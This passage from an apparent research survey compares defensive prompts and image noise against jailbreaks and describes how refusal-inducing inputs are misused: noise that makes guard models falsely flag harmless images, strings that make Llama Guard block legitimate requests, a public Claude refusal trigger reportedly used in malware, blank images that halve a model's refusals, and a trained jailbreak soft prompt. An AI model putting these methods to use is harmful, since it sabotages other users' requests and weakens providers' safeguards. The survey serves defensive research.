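| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 76% | 8% (examples) | 6% (RPO) |
| GPT-4, PAIR | 50% | 10% (examples) | 6% (RPO) |
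| GPT-3.5, five attacks | 42.2% | 6.4% (self-reminder) | 2.6% (PAT) |
| GPT-4, five attacks | 15.2% | 4.2% (self-reminder) | 0.8% (PAT) |
| MiniGPT-4, toxic text | 37.2% | 25.9% (sentence) | 25.0% (UniGuard) |
| InstructBLIP, toxic text | 59.8% | 43.8% (sentence) | 59.4% (UniGuard) |

"Examples" are a few sample exchanges in the prompt. Both UniGuard columns include its image noise. The optimized strings do slightly better in most rows, but the eight-word sentence did far better on InstructBLIP. Without the noise, the optimized string beat that sentence by 11 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5, the model used for the search. At least part of what the search found was therefore specific to LLaVA.

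Zhang and colleagues also compared PAT with AdaShield-S, a hand-written prompt, on two vision-language models. AdaShield-S resisted more attacks in seven of eight comparisons, but its developers wrote it for attacks in images, while PAT was trained only on text.

None of these comparisons controls for length. A fair test of RPO would compare it with the best of several hand-written 20-token instructions, chosen on Llama-2 and placed in the same position on the other models. A random 20-token string would show how much any added text disrupts attacks. PAIR should be run separately against each version, because reusing attacks generated without a defense could make that defense look stronger than it is.

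If the written instruction matched RPO on the new models but not on Llama-2, the search would mainly have found something specific to Llama-2, and a provider that rents its model could skip the search. If RPO stayed clearly ahead on every model, the search would have found a way to strengthen refusal that works across models and that people had missed. The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, because PAT's clearest advantage over the self-reminder on the GPT models was that it disrupted ordinary conversation less.

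## How inputs that cause refusal can be misused

Defensive inputs make refusal more likely, and people other than the provider can exploit this effect. Someone can add noise to their own photograph to stop models from analyzing it, but a saboteur can use similar noise to make other people's legitimate requests fail. The training that produces a safer prompt can also produce a jailbreak if someone swaps the targets. The possible damage depends largely on who can get such an input to a model and how many models it affects.

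### Noise that keeps a photograph private

Anyone can download a vision-language model and run it on thousands of pictures from social media to find out who is in them and where they were taken. Shao, Liu and colleagues designed ImageProtector to prevent this (*Leave My Images Alone*, 2026). Before posting a photo, its owner adds faint noise that makes a model refuse to answer questions about it.

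The owner doesn't know what a stranger will ask, so a language model first writes 50 general questions about pictures. If x is the photo, n the noise, q a question and r a refusal sentence, the search is:

min over n of [ average over q of −ln p(r | x + n, q) ]

Noise added to a photo can make a model refuse questions about it. The search for this noise uses the same refusal loss as RPO and PAT, but applies it to every question instead of only harmful ones. Each pixel value must stay within 8 brightness levels of the original. The search must be repeated for each photo, which takes about 46 minutes on one graphics processor. Also averaging the loss over several models produces noise that works on all of them.

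The researchers tested six open models with questions that the search had not used. On average, the models refused 86% of questions about protected photos, with rates from 81% for InstructBLIP to 93% for MiniGPT-4. In longer conversations, LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate fell from 88% to about 70%.

A stranger can remove most of ImageProtector's protection by adding slight random noise to a picture. This reduced refusals to almost zero, but it also lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on unprotected pictures from 92% to about 80%. Shao and colleagues argue that this loss discourages removal. However, a stranger who added noise only after a refusal could avoid losing accuracy on unprotected pictures. ImageProtector is therefore more likely to stop careless mass analysis than analysis by someone who knows about it.

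The same researchers had already published the method as an attack, with the same loss and noise limit, in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They imagined a company that posts such pictures online so that users of a rival's model get unexplained refusals. In one test, noise made for LLaVA-1.5 caused refusals only 1% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, and 8% on Qwen-VL-Chat. This limited transfer would suit the company, because its own model would keep working, but it is a serious weakness for someone protecting a photo. The noise protects only against the models it was made for, so the photo's owner has to guess which model a stranger will use.

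### Safe pictures that a guard model blocks

Many services use a guard model, which labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model receives it. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, tested whether noise could make guard models block harmless pictures. In their scenario, a saboteur adds the noise to ordinary pictures of landscapes or pets and posts them online. Other people download the pictures and use them in requests to a service such as an image editor, which then rejects the requests.

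The four guard models in the test flagged the original pictures at most 0.4% of the time. After an attacker added noise of up to 16 brightness levels, the models flagged the pictures in 76% to 86% of realistic requests, even though the attacker did not know the wording of those requests in advance. The attacker could also choose the false label. When targeted this way, Llama Guard 3 Vision labeled harmless pictures as violent crime 81% of the time and as sex-related crime 80% of the time. If a service penalizes accounts for such violations, an innocent user could lose access without learning why.

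Shi and colleagues also tried Shao and colleagues' 2024 method on the guard models, which flagged 60% to 69% of the resulting pictures. The same search that protects a photo from analysis can therefore make a guard model block it, with only a change of target.

Simple image processing helped only a little. In a test with weaker noise, blurring reduced false alarms from 78% to 67%, and compression reduced them to 71%. Blurring worked much better against jailbreak images in UniGuard's tests, where it halved the attack success rate. The false-alarm attack is limited mainly because noise made for one guard model worked on another at most 3.7% of the time, so a service with a private guard model is much less exposed than one whose guard model anyone can download.

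In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found a similar weakness in guard models for text. Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of legitimate requests. The attacker first has to get the string into someone else's request, for example by offering a prompt template that contains it. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 worked 66% of the time on its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, but 0.7% on GPT-4o.

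They also tried two remedies, randomly changing the prompt and adding a second optimized string to counteract the first. Both made the attack less successful, but the guard model then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones. Adding a defensive string is therefore not a reliable remedy for this kind of attack.

### A refusal trigger in public documentation

These were all laboratory tests, but people have used a published refusal trigger on real systems. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, included a fixed test string that made Claude models return a refusal, so developers could check how their software responded. The string was a built-in trigger rather than the product of a search, and anyone could put it in text that Claude might read.

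The website owner aphyr used the string for protection and explained in *Blocking Claude* how to put it in web pages so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read them. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette described the same string as a way to disrupt services, cited a case of its use in malware, and noted that, as of May 2026, Anthropic had changed the behavior and the string no longer worked. Olejnik warned that if software uses a model to inspect documents, a document containing such a string can end the inspection before the checks run.

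This case shows that people will find both protective and hostile uses for a refusal trigger once it is public. Optimized strings might not work as well outside a laboratory, because they rely on learned patterns, which are less predictable than a built-in trigger.

### What an empty picture does

Even an image without any noise can change how often a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. None of the requests mentioned an image. The researchers tested 17 open-weight checkpoints (saved versions of models), five of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 22 settings.

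They measured the general readiness to refuse with c, which Gupta and Tanwisuth also used for system prompts. The blank image clearly changed c in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The table shows some of the larger changes.

| Model | Harmless refused, text only | Harmless refused, blank image | Harmful refused, text only | Harmful refused, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
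| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Mixed" | 56.8% | 71.9% | 87.2% | 95.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 23.8% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9% | 3.0% | 90.7% | 71.0% |

In the 14 settings where both refusal rates changed clearly, they moved in the same direction. The blank image therefore mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, much as rewording a safety prompt does. The direction is hard to predict. The two LLaVA checkpoints come from the same safety-training project, yet one refused more with the blank image and the other refused less, and the researchers do not know why.

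An ordinary photograph usually had about the same effect as the blank image. Text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed this comparison. In most models, then, the presence of an image matters more than its content or the added length.

The researchers traced part of the effect in Qwen3-VL-8B to the activation at the last input token. They calculated the average change that the blank image made to this activation, then added that change to the activation for each of 100 harmless requests without an image. The number of refusals rose from 44 to 65, while adding a random change of the same size resulted in 39 refusals. DRO's training also acts on this activation, so a blank image can affect refusal partly through the same point in the model.

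Attaching a blank image to harmful requests halved Pixtral-12B's refusal rate. The attack is easy, and a filter for harmful images has nothing to detect. The tests counted refusals but did not check whether the model's other responses were harmful, so the benefit to an attacker may be smaller than the drop in refusals suggests.

Researchers testing an image defense should compare it with a blank image as well as with no image. Suppose a provider attaches a learned image to text requests on Gemma-3-12B, and refusals of harmful requests rise from 76.9% to 94%. A blank image alone raises the rate to 92.5%, so the learning contributed only 1.5 of the roughly 17 percentage points gained.

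UniGuard, AsD and DAVSP change an image the user has already supplied, so the presence of an image cannot explain their results. The appropriate control for these methods is an unoptimized pattern, such as the border of random pixels in DAVSP's tests.

### One training procedure, two opposite prompts

A method from 2024 trains a defensive prompt and a jailbreak together. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, start from two hand-written instructions, one telling the model to be safe and the other telling it to follow any request. They turn both into soft prompts and train them on replies to 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions:

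- **The safeguarding prompt** makes refusals of unsafe instructions more probable and compliant replies less probable.
- **The adversarial prompt** makes compliant replies more probable and refusals less probable.

Both losses have the same extra term to preserve normal answers to safe instructions. They differ only in that the refusals and the compliant replies swap places. Training takes less than three minutes per model on one data-center graphics processor.

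Contrastive decoding then uses both prompts to choose each word of the reply. The model processes the user's request once with each prompt and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If S is a token's score with the safeguarding prompt and A its score with the adversarial prompt, the final score is:

S − 0.5 × A

Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only two options. "Sorry" scores 4 with the safeguarding prompt and 1 with the adversarial one, while "Sure" scores 3 and 5. With the safeguarding prompt alone, "Sorry" has a probability of 73%. Subtracting half of each adversarial-prompt score changes the scores to 3.5 for "Sorry" and 0.5 for "Sure", which raises the probability of "Sorry" to 95%. The adversarial prompt helps by showing which tokens the model favors when it complies.

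Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmless replies rose from 71.4% with a hand-written safety prompt to 92.4% with this method. The adversarial prompt contributed to the increase on at least some models. On a version of Llama-2 without safety training, removing the prompt lowered the share of harmless replies on one test set from 95% to 68%.

Zhao and colleagues describe the adversarial prompt as a jailbreak in the form of embeddings. A provider that uses their method therefore has to keep a jailbreak for its own model on its servers.

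### If the embeddings or the code become public

A leaked adversarial prompt would be of limited use to attackers. Using it requires inserting its vectors into the model, and a service that accepts only text and images does not allow that. Someone who runs an open model can insert them, but can also train an adversarial prompt in a few minutes. The leak would mainly help insiders, or users of a service that accepts embeddings.

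The risk of publishing a defensive input is better documented. Attackers can include the input when they search for attacks, as the tests with a known PAT prefix showed. Publishing DefensiveTokens would allow the same search, but outsiders still could not type the tokens into a web page or document to sabotage other people's requests.

A published text string has no such protection. Someone could paste a defensive suffix into a web page to try to make models that read it refuse to continue. This is plausible, but the RPO and PAT strings would probably work poorly, since their developers found few signs that they cause refusals in ordinary use. A saboteur would do better to search for a new string that causes harmless requests to be refused, as Zhang, Xiong and Mao did.

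Training code makes it easier to find inputs that cause refusal. With the Safety Operator, for example, a saboteur could get a prompt that makes a model refuse harmless requests by setting the weight on those requests too low. But GCG has been public since 2023, and anyone who can use it to make a model refuse can also make it comply. Releasing the code for one more defense therefore helps attackers less than releasing the exact string a provider uses.

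### Whether one break exposes similar defenses

A provider that keeps its defensive input private may still be vulnerable if others have published defenses made in the same way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for image defenses, including purifiers, programs that blur, compress or partly regenerate an image to remove an attacker's changes before a classifier processes it.

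Attack images made without considering purifiers fooled the classifier only 16% of the time, on average, when it was protected by one of eight purifiers. Attack images made with only a ninth purifier in place fooled the classifier 79% of the time behind the same eight. Wang and colleagues conclude that defenses with the same goal tend to leave the same parts of an image open to attack.

All the purifiers protected the same classifier, which may have helped the attacks carry over. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because when the researchers used a simple blur as the ninth purifier, the attacks succeeded only 7% to 13% of the time behind four of the more elaborate purifiers.

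They found a weaker form of the effect in LLaVA-1.5 with three image encoders that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Attack images made for one of these encoders caused wrong answers 13% to 14% of the time on that one and 6% to 12% of the time on the other two. Attacks made for the ordinary CLIP encoder succeeded less than 1% of the time on the robust encoders. The robust encoders blocked most attacks, but an attack that got past one had a good chance of getting past another.

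Wang and colleagues excluded defenses that only detect attacks, and they did not test defensive strings, soft prompts or learned borders. Their results therefore apply to defensive inputs only by analogy. The closest case is two providers that run the same open model with different prefixes from the same search, because only the defense would differ, as with the purifiers. An attack that beat one prefix might well beat the other, but this is a conjecture.

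Noise that caused refusals or false alarms on one vision-language model or guard model seldom worked on another. The same noise is therefore more likely to disrupt many deployments of one popular open model than the services of several companies that each train their own.

### Reducing the risk

Secrecy gives some protection, as PAT's results show, but a provider's prefix is easier to keep secret than the weights of an open guard model. Secrecy doesn't help against blank images, which any user can attach. Providers of vision-language models should instead measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with and without an image, before they adjust a defensive prompt.

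Varying the defense between deployments could limit the damage from a single break, provided that the variants have different weaknesses. Suppose a provider chooses at random among ten prefixes, and an attack succeeds 25% of the time against one of them. If it succeeds 20% of the time against each of the others, its average success rate is 20.5%, so the variation has achieved little. If it succeeds only 2% of the time against each of the others, the average falls to 4.3%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend designing defenses with different weaknesses instead of merely switching between them. An attacker who learned all ten prefixes could still search for an input that works against all of them.

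Providers can also restrict who may add inputs that cause refusal. Olejnik recommends removing reserved strings from outside text before it reaches the model and keeping untrusted text separate from instructions. Similarly, if a provider stores soft prompts as special tokens, users should not be able to insert one by typing its name. Snare's trap tokens are harder to restrict because they are part of the ordinary vocabulary. Someone could plant a single trap token in another person's prompt and cause that prompt to be flagged.

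No filter can include every optimized string or noise pattern in advance, so services also need to handle false refusals. Olejnik advises treating a forced stop as an incomplete check and repeating the check by other means. A service could recheck a blocked picture with a second guard model that uses a different image encoder, since noise made for one guard model rarely affected another. If the two disagree, a person could review the picture. Releasing it automatically would let harmful pictures through whenever either guard model missed them. A saboteur might also make noise that works on both, as Shao and colleagues did with three vision-language models at once, but would need access to both.
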